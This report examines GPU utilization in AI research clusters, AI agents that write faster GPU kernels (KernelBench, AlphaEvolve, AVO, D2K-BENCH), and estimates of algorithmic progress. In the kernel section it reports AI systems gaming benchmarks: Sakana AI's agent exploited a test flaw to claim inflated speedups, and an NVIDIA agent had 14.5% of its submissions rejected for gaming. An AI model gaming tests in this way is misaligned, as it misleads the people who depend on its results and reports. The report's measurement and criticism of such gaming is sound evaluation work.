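GPU busy time shows only whether any kernel is running, while SM utilization also reflects how much of the chip is in use. SMs, or streaming multiprocessors, are the processing units of an NVIDIA GPU, and SM utilization is the share of time each one has work, averaged over all of them. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* that an SM counts as active even while its work is waiting for data from memory. Such waiting raises SM utilization but not MFU.

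Suppose a kernel runs continuously on 27 of an A100's 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and those SMs do useful arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. Busy time is then 100%, SM utilization is 25% and MFU is 10%.

Real measurements differ by similar amounts. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, warn that NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool can show 100% utilization for a job that uses one unit out of 108. Large, well-tuned runs have a gap too. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, profile one GPU in a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s during a benchmark that trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 of them. The GPU was busy for about 98% of each step and idle for 1.9%, but the run's MFU was 38%, measured against the 8-bit peak. Communication, which counts as busy time but adds nothing to MFU, took up 16% of the step.

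### Measurements from five clusters

SAKURAONE provides the clearest comparison of small and large jobs, because a single project, which adapted existing language models to Japanese medicine, had the whole cluster to itself. Each node, or server, has eight GPUs. The median GPU busy time was 23.4% for jobs on one node and 17.7% for jobs on two, but 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes.

Sheinberg and colleagues monitored a Princeton University cluster in the autumn of 2024. Half of the 7,399 jobs averaged below 5% SM utilization, and the whole cluster averaged 29%. Researchers still typically waited nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, because each job reserves its GPUs exclusively. Chemists and engineers used most of the GPU time, so this is only indirect evidence about AI research. University clusters also run more short jobs, debugging runs and interactive sessions than many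 commercial ones, according to *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026).

Two older traces show how AI work has changed. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers Philly, a Microsoft cluster, in late 2017. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data centre with two clusters for language models, Seren and Kalos.

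| Cluster | Work | Measured | Busy time | SM utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | Deep learning for many teams | Late 2017 | 52% on average | Not measured |
| Acme | Language models | March–August 2023 | Medians of 97% and 99% | Median of about 40% |
| Princeton | Science and engineering | Autumn 2024 | Not reported | 29% overall, under 5% for half of jobs |
| SAKURAONE | One language-model project | December 2024–March 2025 | Median of 18% to 98%, depending on job size | Not reported |
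| Perlmutter, a US supercomputer | General science | March 2025 | Median of 38% for jobs on one node | Not compared here |

Jeon and colleagues call their 52% an upper bound on the real use of the processing units. At Philly, jobs on 16 GPUs had a lower busy time (40%) than jobs on one GPU (52%), the opposite of the pattern at SAKURAONE. Splitting jobs between servers and sharing connections with other jobs may explain this. In a controlled test, a two-GPU job had a busy time of 58% on one server, 50% when split between two, and about 37% when other jobs competed for the same connections. Faster networks and better parallel programs have since made large training jobs the best at keeping GPUs busy, though not in every field. On Perlmutter, the median busy time was about 20% for jobs on more than 512 GPUs, which Cankur and colleagues attribute to communication and synchronization.

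### Why the GPUs sit idle

Many small jobs need a GPU for only part of the time they hold it. At SAKURAONE, small jobs included preparing datasets and evaluating models, whose speed often depends on the CPU or storage system. The Acme study breaks down one evaluation of a language model on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. Loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time, and testing the programs the model wrote took another 19%. The GPU was idle during both stages, so it was in use for only about half of the job. For some other benchmarks, scoring the answers left the GPU idle for up to 30 minutes.

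A small model can also leave most of the chip idle while a kernel is running, because its matrices don't divide into enough tiles to occupy every unit. This gets worse with each new generation of chips, as the number of units grows. NVIDIA's P100 had 56 units, the V100 had 80 and the A100 has 108, so an experiment that just filled a P100 would occupy about half of an A100. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Horizontally Fused Training Array*, add that researchers often lack the expertise to optimize their programs. Often they only know how to process more examples at once, which can make a network learn worse.

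Failed jobs can be common and still waste little GPU time. At SAKURAONE, 17% of jobs failed, but they used only 0.3% of GPU time because most crashed early. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5%. Konishi and colleagues don't regard this as waste, because researchers set generous time limits and cancel a run once it has converged or is no longer useful. At Philly, cancelled and failed jobs together used 55% of GPU time.

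Stopping jobs earlier might save more. Philly jobs that finished normally and logged their loss spent an average of 62% of their GPU time on the last 0.1% of improvement. Some of that time may have been useful, because a researcher comparing two good methods may need to detect differences that small.

GPUs also sit idle between jobs, and utilization figures for individual jobs leave this time out. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes academic use as intense during training and close to zero between experiments. It puts expected average utilization below 30% when each researcher has a separate machine, but this figure is not a measurement. Shared clusters reduce these gaps, but their schedulers depend on users' estimates of how long jobs will take. At Princeton, only about a fifth of those estimates were within a factor of two of the actual time.

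### What the idle capacity is worth

At SAKURAONE, jobs on one to four nodes made up 86% of all jobs but used only 4.6% of GPU time. If they had needed no GPU time, the cluster could have done about 5% more work. Jobs on 17 or more nodes used 73.3%, so making them 10% faster would have freed 6.7% of GPU time, more than the small jobs used in total.

Medium-sized jobs, those on 5 to 16 nodes, could have saved somewhat more GPU time. They used the remaining 22%, and the median busy time for jobs of roughly this size ranged from 42% to 92%. Even if all of them had been busy 42% of the time, eliminating their idle time would have freed only about 13% of the cluster. GPU time was divided even more unevenly among jobs on Kalos, the newer of Acme's two clusters. Evaluations made up 92.9% of its jobs but used 0.8% of its GPU time, while pretraining (the main training of a language model) used 94%.

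These figures seem to conflict with estimates of what AI companies spend on research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of each company's research and development compute budget that went to the final training runs of its released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, the last two both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and unreleased models. The share also excludes "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for a final run.

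The two sets of figures are compatible because one groups GPU time by job size and the other groups spending by purpose, and an experiment can be a large job. Many of SAKURAONE's large jobs were trials of different datasets and base models. A company could spend 90% of its research budget on experiments and still have little idle capacity if most of that money went to experiments on hundreds of well-used GPUs. The SAKURAONE project also started from finished models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so it could skip most of the small-scale architecture research that a frontier company has to do.

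Denain and Wu's figures are for spending, not FLOP. They expect research jobs to have a lower MFU than final runs because of debugging, failures and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs got twice as many FLOP per dollar as its other work, their 9.6% of the spending would buy 17.5% of the FLOP. The spending shares are also uncertain, because to convert the Chinese models' training FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu had to assume an MFU, mostly 15% to 35% for pretraining.

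The share of GPU time that goes to small jobs is the most important missing number for judging a frontier company's idle capacity. Wang and colleagues found that groups of similar single-GPU jobs used 46.2% of all GPU hours at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. That is ten times the share of small jobs at SAKURAONE. If the small jobs ran three times as fast, then by Amdahl's law SAKURAONE could do 1.03 times as much work and the Vector Institute 1.45 times as much. Frontier companies could be near either figure.

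There is also little public information about their utilization. *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1 jer nije mogao riješiti probleme*, an article on the Croatian technology site Bug, cites a report by The Information that FLOP utilization was about 11% at xAI's Colossus data centre, compared with about 40% at competing laboratories. The 11% figure is second-hand and doesn't separate experiments from flagship runs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so even a 3% saving from better utilization would be worth about $1.5 billion, though part of that budget pays for answering users' requests.

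### Sharing a GPU and fusing small runs

The simplest remedy is to run several jobs on one GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from different programs run at the same time, and its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a chip into up to seven isolated parts. With either method, each program still starts its own kernels and reserves its own memory, so some of the waste remains.

Wang and colleagues avoid this duplication by merging the programs. A researcher tuning a network often trains many copies that have the same layers and dimensions and differ only in a setting such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change. Their software, HFTA, stacks the inputs and parameters of matching layers so that a single kernel processes all the copies, and the optimizer multiplies by a list of learning rates instead of one. Stacked convolutions become a grouped convolution.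 That operation used a GPU poorly when it replaced one large convolution, but here it replaces many small ones that would each have left the GPU mostly idle. The copies never exchange information, so each learns what it would have learned alone.

On three types of GPU and six kinds of network, HFTA trained 2.4 to 11.5 times as many examples per second as running one job per GPU. It was 1.25 to 4.7 times as fast as MPS and 1.3 to 4.9 times as fast as MIG. In four complete tuning tasks, it cut total GPU hours by a factor of up to 5.1. These are systems gains, since each network does the same arithmetic and learns the same things.

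The method works only for jobs that are nearly identical and small enough to fit in memory together. At Princeton, more than 70% of jobs used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory, which leaves plenty of room for sharing. At Kalos, half of the GPUs used more than 60 of their 80 gigabytes, and the Acme study suggests that sharing may not suit language-model development.

### Better scheduling

Acme's engineers built an evaluation system that fetches each model separately from the evaluation jobs, scores the outputs without tying up a GPU, and spreads the test sets evenly over the GPUs. A round of evaluations finished up to 1.8 times as fast. Even if GPU time fell by the same factor, this would free less than 0.4% of Kalos's GPU time, because evaluations used so little of it. The main benefit is that researchers find out sooner how a model is doing. Evaluations had waited longer in the queue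 than other jobs, since Acme reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining.

Konishi and colleagues suggest pausing a long run just after it saves its progress, running the waiting short jobs, and resuming the long run, but they haven't measured the effect. Jeon and colleagues recommend trying each new job on a single GPU first, to catch simple programming mistakes before the job occupies more GPUs.

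### Experiments around the clock

Some of these remedies have existed for years, yet much capacity still sits idle, probably partly because researchers' time is expensive. Denain and Wu assume that an H800 costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. Leaving one idle for a 12-hour night wastes $18 to $36, which is hardly worth an hour of a skilled engineer's time.

An automated researcher, meaning an AI system that proposes, runs and judges experiments with little human help, could change this calculation if it costs little to run. It could start new runs at any hour, monitor every loss curve, stop hopeless runs and merge similar ones. If one person uses a machine 30% of the time, an automated researcher working without breaks could run up to 3.3 times as many experiments on it.

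A cluster with a long queue would gain much less from constant submissions. At Princeton, jobs were already waiting for days, so extra ones would only lengthen the queue. An automated researcher would have to improve the jobs themselves, by moving data preparation off the GPU or packing several runs onto one chip. It could also lower utilization if it tested thousands of ideas in small, hastily written programs, because small jobs would then take up a larger share of GPU time. The AI system would also need its own GPUs.

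Running more experiments may or may not speed up research in proportion, but the hardware limits how much faster each one can run. Raising a small experiment's MFU from 10% to a flagship run's 40% makes it four times faster. After that, the automated researcher faces the same bottlenecks as the engineers who tune the largest runs.

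## What have AI systems achieved in speeding up kernels and training code?

AI systems have written attention kernels slightly faster than the best human-written ones, and have made poorly optimized programs many times faster. Reported speedups depend heavily on how slow the original code was, so we can infer little from the largest ones about how much faster a well-tuned training run could get.

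### The search loop

Most of these systems are agents, meaning language models that can edit files and run programs over many steps. An agent starts with a reference program, which defines the correct result, and a list of input sizes. The reference usually uses PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks. The agent writes a candidate kernel and compiles it. A test program then runs the kernel and the reference on the same random inputs and rejects the kernel if the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If the kernel passes, the test program times it over many runs, and a profiler measures where the time went, such as how long the matrix units waited for data. The agent uses these measurements to write the next version.

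Testing the code can take longer than writing it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each part of one 40-attempt search took. The language model took 21% of the time, while compiling, running and profiling took 79%. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast language model would have made this search only 1.27 times faster.

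The agent also needs a rule for when to stop. Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA calculated a speed-of-light bound for each problem and ended the search once a kernel came close to that bound or stopped improving. This saved 19% to 43% of the tokens while keeping at least 95% of the speedup.

### KernelBench and the first claims

KernelBench, a set of 270 problems published in 2025, became a standard test for such agents. The problems have four levels: single operations, short sequences of operations, whole network architectures, and full models. An AI system's score is the share of problems for which it writes a correct kernel whose speedup over plain PyTorch exceeds a chosen factor. Plain PyTorch runs each operation as a separate kernel.

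Early AI-written kernels were often slower than the code they were meant to replace. On 59 KernelBench problems, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote kernels that ran at 0.4 times PyTorch's speed on average. Hari and colleagues then gave the agent a compact programming language that exposes only the important choices, such as tile sizes, and leaves the details to a compiler. With the same number of attempts, the average rose to 1.27 times PyTorch's speed, and to 1.56 times when the agent could also see the speed-of-light bounds. With both aids, the larger GPT-5 reached 2.07 times PyTorch's speed.

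Some early claims were far too high. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Outside users soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test, and the company acknowledged the error and revised its claims. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later listed the system's average speedup on the second level of KernelBench as 1.36 on an H100.

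Gaming the test in this way is still common. NVIDIA researchers built SOL-ExecBench, a newer benchmark with 235 problems from 124 AI models, and rejected 14.5% of their own agent's submissions for gaming (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). Without similar filtering, Hari and colleagues would have overstated their speedups by a factor of up to 1.9.

The choice of average can also inflate an honest result. On the second level of KernelBench, the system that Zeng and colleagues built has an arithmetic mean speedup of 22 on an A100 but a geometric mean of only 2.7. A few extreme cases can cause a gap like this. If nine kernels gain nothing and a tenth becomes 200 times faster, the arithmetic mean is 21 and the geometric mean is 1.7, which is much closer to what a typical kernel gained.

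### AlphaEvolve and 1% of a training run

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster on average, and that this cut the training time of its Gemini frontier models by 1%. AlphaEvolve, which also found a new way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices, keeps a collection of programs and their scores. A fixed procedure picks some programs that score well or differ from the rest, a language model writes a new program based on them, and an automatic test scores the result.

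Amdahl's law explains why a 23% kernel speedup cut training time by only 1%. If the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by 19%. For this to save 1% of training time, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the total. Even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have made training only about 6% faster.

Even a 1% saving is worthwhile at this scale. The 54 days of Llama 3's training on 16,384 GPUs used about 21 million GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, 1% of that is worth roughly $300,000 to $600,000, which would pay for a lot of automated searching.

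### Seven days on one attention kernel

The attention kernels in FlashAttention-4 and NVIDIA's cuDNN library are harder to improve, because experts spent months tuning them for the B200. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that beat both. Its agent decides for itself what to read, which earlier versions to compare, and when to test, whereas in AlphaEvolve a fixed procedure prompts the model for one program at a time. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and could consult hardware manuals and FlashAttention-4's source code.

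The agent worked for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions, each at least as fast as the best before it. When it got stuck, a supervising mechanism reviewed the whole history and suggested new directions. This supervision mattered more than the reference material. In 24-hour tests on a different attention kernel, the running time was 18.4 microseconds with the full system, 18.8 without the reference material, and 34.6 without the supervision.

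In causal attention, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. In dense attention, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts and about as fast as both rivals on short ones. These tests used the four text lengths that guided the search. Across a wider set of 80 combinations of batch size, text length and attention type, the kernel averaged 3% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 10% faster than cuDNN, so the speedup extended beyond the original test.

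The kernel's top speed was 1,668 trillion FLOP/s, 74% of the B200's 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion. A perfect kernel could be at most 1.35 times as fast at that precision, and the practical limit is lower because the chip's clock slows under heavy load. FlashAttention-4 had already reached 71% of peak.

Human engineers have found gains of similar size, such as Stashuk and colleagues' 13% in dense forward attention.

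### How the gains tapered

AVO's speed rose in jumps with long plateaus between them. The five largest came at versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33. Chen and colleagues measured the last three separately by comparing each version with the one before it:

| Version | Change | Dense attention | Causal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Always calculates the correction to the running output, instead of first checking whether it is necessary | 8.1% faster | 1.6% faster |
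| 30 | Starts correcting one tile's output while the matrix units are still working on another tile | 1.1% faster | 0.4% faster |
| 33 | Gives more registers (the chip's fastest storage) to the threads that correct the output | 2.1% faster | No measurable change |

The gain at version 20 came from removing a delay in the agent's earlier code. The old version skipped unneeded corrections, but threads had to wait for one another while they checked. The new version multiplies by 1 when no correction is needed, which takes less time than the check.

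Version 33 was a finer adjustment to how registers are divided among groups of threads. FlashAttention-4 gives 192 registers to each group that calculates the softmax, 80 to each group that corrects the output, and 48 to each of the others. The profiler showed that the correcting threads were running out of registers and had to use slower memory, while the softmax threads had registers to spare. The agent changed the numbers to 184, 88 and 56, which keeps the total the same.

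Versions 30 and 33 together made dense attention 3.2% faster and causal attention 0.4% faster. The seven versions after version 33 brought no comparable speedup. Chen and colleagues call this diminishing returns and don't claim the final kernel is the best possible.

The same system gained much more on kernels that had received less attention from experts:

| Kernel | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
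| Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention | Flash Linear Attention, an open-source library | Up to 4.1× |
| Mixture-of-experts layer at 8 bits | Reference kernel from FlashInfer-Bench | 1.60× |
| Sparse attention | Kernel by the model's developer, MiniMax | 1.49× |
| Grouped matrix multiplication at 4 bits | OpenAI's Triton kernel | 1.10× |
| Triangle attention, used to predict protein structures | NVIDIA's cuEquivariance library | 1.05× to 1.06× |
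| Causal attention | NVIDIA's cuDNN library | Up to 1.035× |

A company that adopts a new architecture may therefore gain more from such an agent than a company that trains ordinary Transformers, because experts haven't yet had time to optimize the new architecture's kernels.

AVO's attention kernel would save very little training time for ordinary Transformers, because it covers only the forward pass. If forward attention takes 10% of a training step, a kernel that is 10.5% faster speeds up the step by about 1%. The kernel's best gain over cuDNN is 3.5%, which would speed up the step by about 0.3%.

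### Why the baseline decides the headline

A tenfold speedup over slow code can leave a program further from the hardware's limit than a 3% speedup over fast code. Huang and colleagues used SOLAR, their tool for calculating speed-of-light bounds, to measure how far KernelBench's starting programs are from that limit on an H100. The table gives the average headroom over plain PyTorch and over PyTorch's compiler, which fuses some operations automatically.

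| KernelBench level | Plain PyTorch | Compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.3× | 3.7× |
| Sequences of operations | 21.6× | 14.3× |
| Network architectures | 54.6× | 47.7× |
| Full models | 10.2× | 4.8× |

A kernel that makes a program four times faster would be close to the limit for a typical single operation, but a typical network architecture could still run about 14 times faster. Part of the possible speedup is easy to get, since turning on the compiler takes a few keystrokes and makes the full models about twice as fast.

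No kernel could use all of this headroom, because on-chip memory is limited. With realistic memory sizes, the average headroom over plain PyTorch falls from 4.3 to 1.9 for single operations and from 21.6 to 10.5 for sequences of operations.

SOL-ExecBench builds the bound into its score:

**score = 1 / (1 + (kernel time − bound) / (baseline time − bound))**

Suppose the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that also takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. An incorrect kernel scores 0.

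Lin and colleagues ran their agent on all 235 problems and compared its kernels with the PyTorch reference programs. The median score was 0.732, so the typical kernel closed about 63% of the gap between the reference and the bound. The remaining room for speedup depends on the size of the original gap. A kernel with this score takes 1.4 times as long as the bound if the reference took twice as long, and 4.3 times as long if the reference took ten times as long.

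Across the benchmark, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch was almost uncorrelated with its remaining distance from the bound. Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the bound. Huang and colleagues compared the best running times on SOL-ExecBench with their bounds and found average gaps of 10-fold to 36-fold, depending on the category. Many of the problems have small inputs, so part of these gaps is probably the time needed to start a kernel, which a better kernel can't entirely remove.

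### Results with newer models

The best AI systems can now match or beat expert kernels on a wider range of tasks. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 26 tasks from attention, mixture-of-experts layers and other parts of language models. Each model had up to 350 rounds of tool use per task on B200 GPUs. For the three models that solved every task correctly, the table shows the average speed of their kernels relative to two baselines, calculated by dividing the published scores.

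| Kernels written by | Compared with PyTorch | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48× | 1.15× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25× | 0.59× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23× | 0.56× |
| Human experts | 42× | 1× |

The size of the speedup depends heavily on the baseline. GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 48 times faster than PyTorch but only 15% faster than kernels written by experts. The other two models also beat PyTorch by a wide margin, but their kernels were only a little more than half as fast as the experts'. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the experts may partly reflect the test conditions, because the model could tune each kernel for the few input sizes in the test, while the experts' kernels come from general-purpose libraries.

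The scores rose further when Li and colleagues gave the models written explanations of the experts' designs, without the code. GPT-6 Astra's kernels reached 1.43 times the speed of the experts' kernels, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.59 to 0.99 times that speed. The models could evidently write faster kernels, but on their own they hadn't thought of some of the designs or hadn't fully implemented them.

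One task shows how a kernel can beat a speed-of-light bound without gaming the test. Muon, an optimizer, repeatedly transforms a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix. The reference program recalculates the whole matrix at each of five steps. The experts' method combines several steps into one smaller 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and applies it to the large one only twice. This gives the same result in exact arithmetic with less computation. Some kernels that used such shortcuts ran faster than the bound for the reference program, so Li and colleagues decided not to use the SOL-ExecBench score.

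An AI system that finds a way to compute the same result with less work can therefore exceed a speed limit calculated for the old method. However, no practical shortcut of this kind is known at low precision for the ordinary matrix multiplications that dominate large training runs.

### Help from a human

Fully autonomous agents can still fail on difficult kernels. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to match FlashAttention-3's speed with kernels that use none of NVIDIA's libraries. Their autonomous agent had a profiler, documentation, examples from other kernels and a memory for lessons learned. After 62 hours and $660 of model use, it had reached half that speed. It made all of its real progress in the first 35 of 133 steps, then kept making small changes to the same design.

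The researchers then let a person question an agent as it worked. The person wrote no code but asked, for example, which inputs were lowering the average, or whether a limit the agent had reported was really a hardware limit. This version reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same test. One of the decisive questions led the agent to look outside the kernel, where the program was wasting 2 to 5 microseconds per call by filling an array unnecessarily.

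The comparison uses one run of each version, and the guided agent had already spent two days on a related task. AVO's success shows that an agent can work on attention kernels without human help, but AVO could read FlashAttention-4's source code and didn't have to avoid NVIDIA's libraries.

Oliaro and colleagues went on to produce kernels for two generations of chips and tested them on a broad range of inputs:

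| Chip | Compared with FlashAttention | Compared with the fastest available kernel |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.16× (version 3) | 1.10× |
| B200 | 1.46× (version 4) | 1.07× |

The new B200 kernel's lead shrinks from 46% to 7% when the comparison includes the cuDNN and FlashInfer libraries. On inputs like those in the FlashAttention papers' speed tests, the kernel was 8% slower than the fastest alternative. It gained most on short or unusual inputs, where FlashAttention-4 spends part of its time preparing and starting the kernel.

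### From kernels to whole programs

A kernel that is faster in a test can slow down the model that uses it. Zeng and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system wrote a much faster version of one layer of an image network, but the complete network became slower. The test had timed the layer with inputs that the GPU had to fetch from main memory. In the full network, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in faster memory, and the new kernel's way of reading memory no longer gave it an advantage.

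A kernel can also pass a test but fail in a full model. If it reads slightly past the end of its data, it may pass the test because the neighbouring memory happens to be available, then crash in the model. Zeng and colleagues therefore designed LLM4LLM to install each new kernel in the complete model and keep it only if the results stay correct and the model runs faster.

The tests used ten language models answering requests, rather than training. The average speedup over plain PyTorch was 3.9-fold on an A100 and 7.0-fold on an H100. The four ordinary Transformers gained less, averaging 2.2-fold on the A100 and 2.5-fold on the H100. The largest speedup, 33-fold, was for a small Mamba-family model, whose layers run very slowly in plain PyTorch. Companies that serve many users rarely run plain PyTorch, and attention kernels written by experts remained faster than the AI-generated ones for some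 input sizes. These results are evidence that AI-generated kernels can work inside complete models, but not that a well-run service would become several times faster.

Anthropic has tested its models on a complete training program. Each model receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor (a CPU) and must make that code run as fast as possible. The model can rewrite the code freely, so it can combine many improvements instead of tuning a single kernel. The average speedup Anthropic reported rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

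The starting code must have been very inefficient. If the faster program does the same arithmetic at the same precision on the same processor, a 52-fold speedup means that the original used less than 2% of the processor's peak throughput. No large training run has that much room for speedup. Llama 3's training run, for example, could have been at most 2.4 times faster on the same chips at the same precision.

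The 17-fold rise in Anthropic's figure in less than a year is therefore evidence that AI systems have become much better at this kind of engineering, but not that frontier training can be sped up by a similar factor. Their skill is more useful for hastily written research code, which can be sped up much more.

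## How large are the gains in learning efficiency, and do they depend on scale?

Hardware utilization has stayed roughly flat, but by most estimates the FLOP needed to reach a given performance have fallen several-fold every year. These estimates vary widely, and much of the measured progress may come from growth in compute rather than from a stream of new ideas.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, about 231 of which had enough information to use. The results measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The models differed in size, training data and age, so the researchers needed a formula to separate the effect of better methods from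 that of more computing.

They started from the same kind of scaling law that researchers use to judge low precision, which predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a constant percentage each year. In this formula, a 2020 model performs like a larger 2015 model trained on more text. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up, and the doubling times combine as

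**1 / T(compute) = 1 / T(parameters) + 1 / T(data)**

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version widened this to a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a reduction of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold per year.

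The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extrapolating a halving time of about 7.5 months over nine years, from 2014 to 2023. Other researchers often attach it instead to 2012–2023, the period the data cover. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so it contributed more than better methods did.

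Their approach has trouble separating the effect of better methods from that of bigger computers, because the two arrived together. It also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho later wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that Parker Whitfill has argued this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The formula also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

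The rate of improvement also depends on the accuracy target, at least in image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks.

### Later and faster estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that

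**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To measure k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because within a family the recipe stays the same and only the compute changes. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k. Llama 2 alone gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

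The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI fit a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently.

| Estimate | Mainly covers | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
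| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Anson Ho's own guess, for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | All training | 16× to 60× | (already a range) |

Estimating efficiency gains from only a few models can produce absurd rates. Ho notes for Epoch AI that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Ho also compares models trained with about the same amount of compute, which gives a steadier estimate of a 2- to 5-fold gain each year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

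"Catch-up" in MIRI's title means reaching a level that somebody has already reached. This can take much less compute than getting there first, because a small model can learn from a large one's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute spent on the teacher, and distillation doesn't by itself let the leading developer advance. Catch-up rates are therefore more relevant to how soon a rival can copy a capability than to how fast the best models improve.

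Similar rates can also reflect different kinds of progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. The third concerns the falling cost of running models, which he attributes mostly to distillation.

If learning efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho thinks the two networks look too similar for better algorithms alone to explain a gain that large. He thinks much of the gain probably came from better data, and that a few methods probably became more valuable as training runs grew.

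### The share that comes from data

The most direct test of the first explanation is the experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small networks on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They scored the networks on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 12.

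Together, however, the two changes reduced the compute needed by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, compared with the 44-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains of 3.7 and 12. Patel and Han consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains appear to overlap considerably. Even so, a 15-fold gain is far more than better hardware utilization could ever provide.

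The factor of 12 probably doesn't carry over to the largest models. A small network has little capacity, so removing the worst text helps it a lot, while a large one can absorb more of that text without harm. The measured gain also depends on the tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests reward ordinary English prose. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on models, since many changes to the network served to keep very large runs stable rather than to save FLOP.

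### How a gain can grow with compute

For the second explanation we need to compare two methods over a range of budgets. Let E be the loss that no model can remove. In many experiments, the rest of the loss falls as a power of the training compute C:

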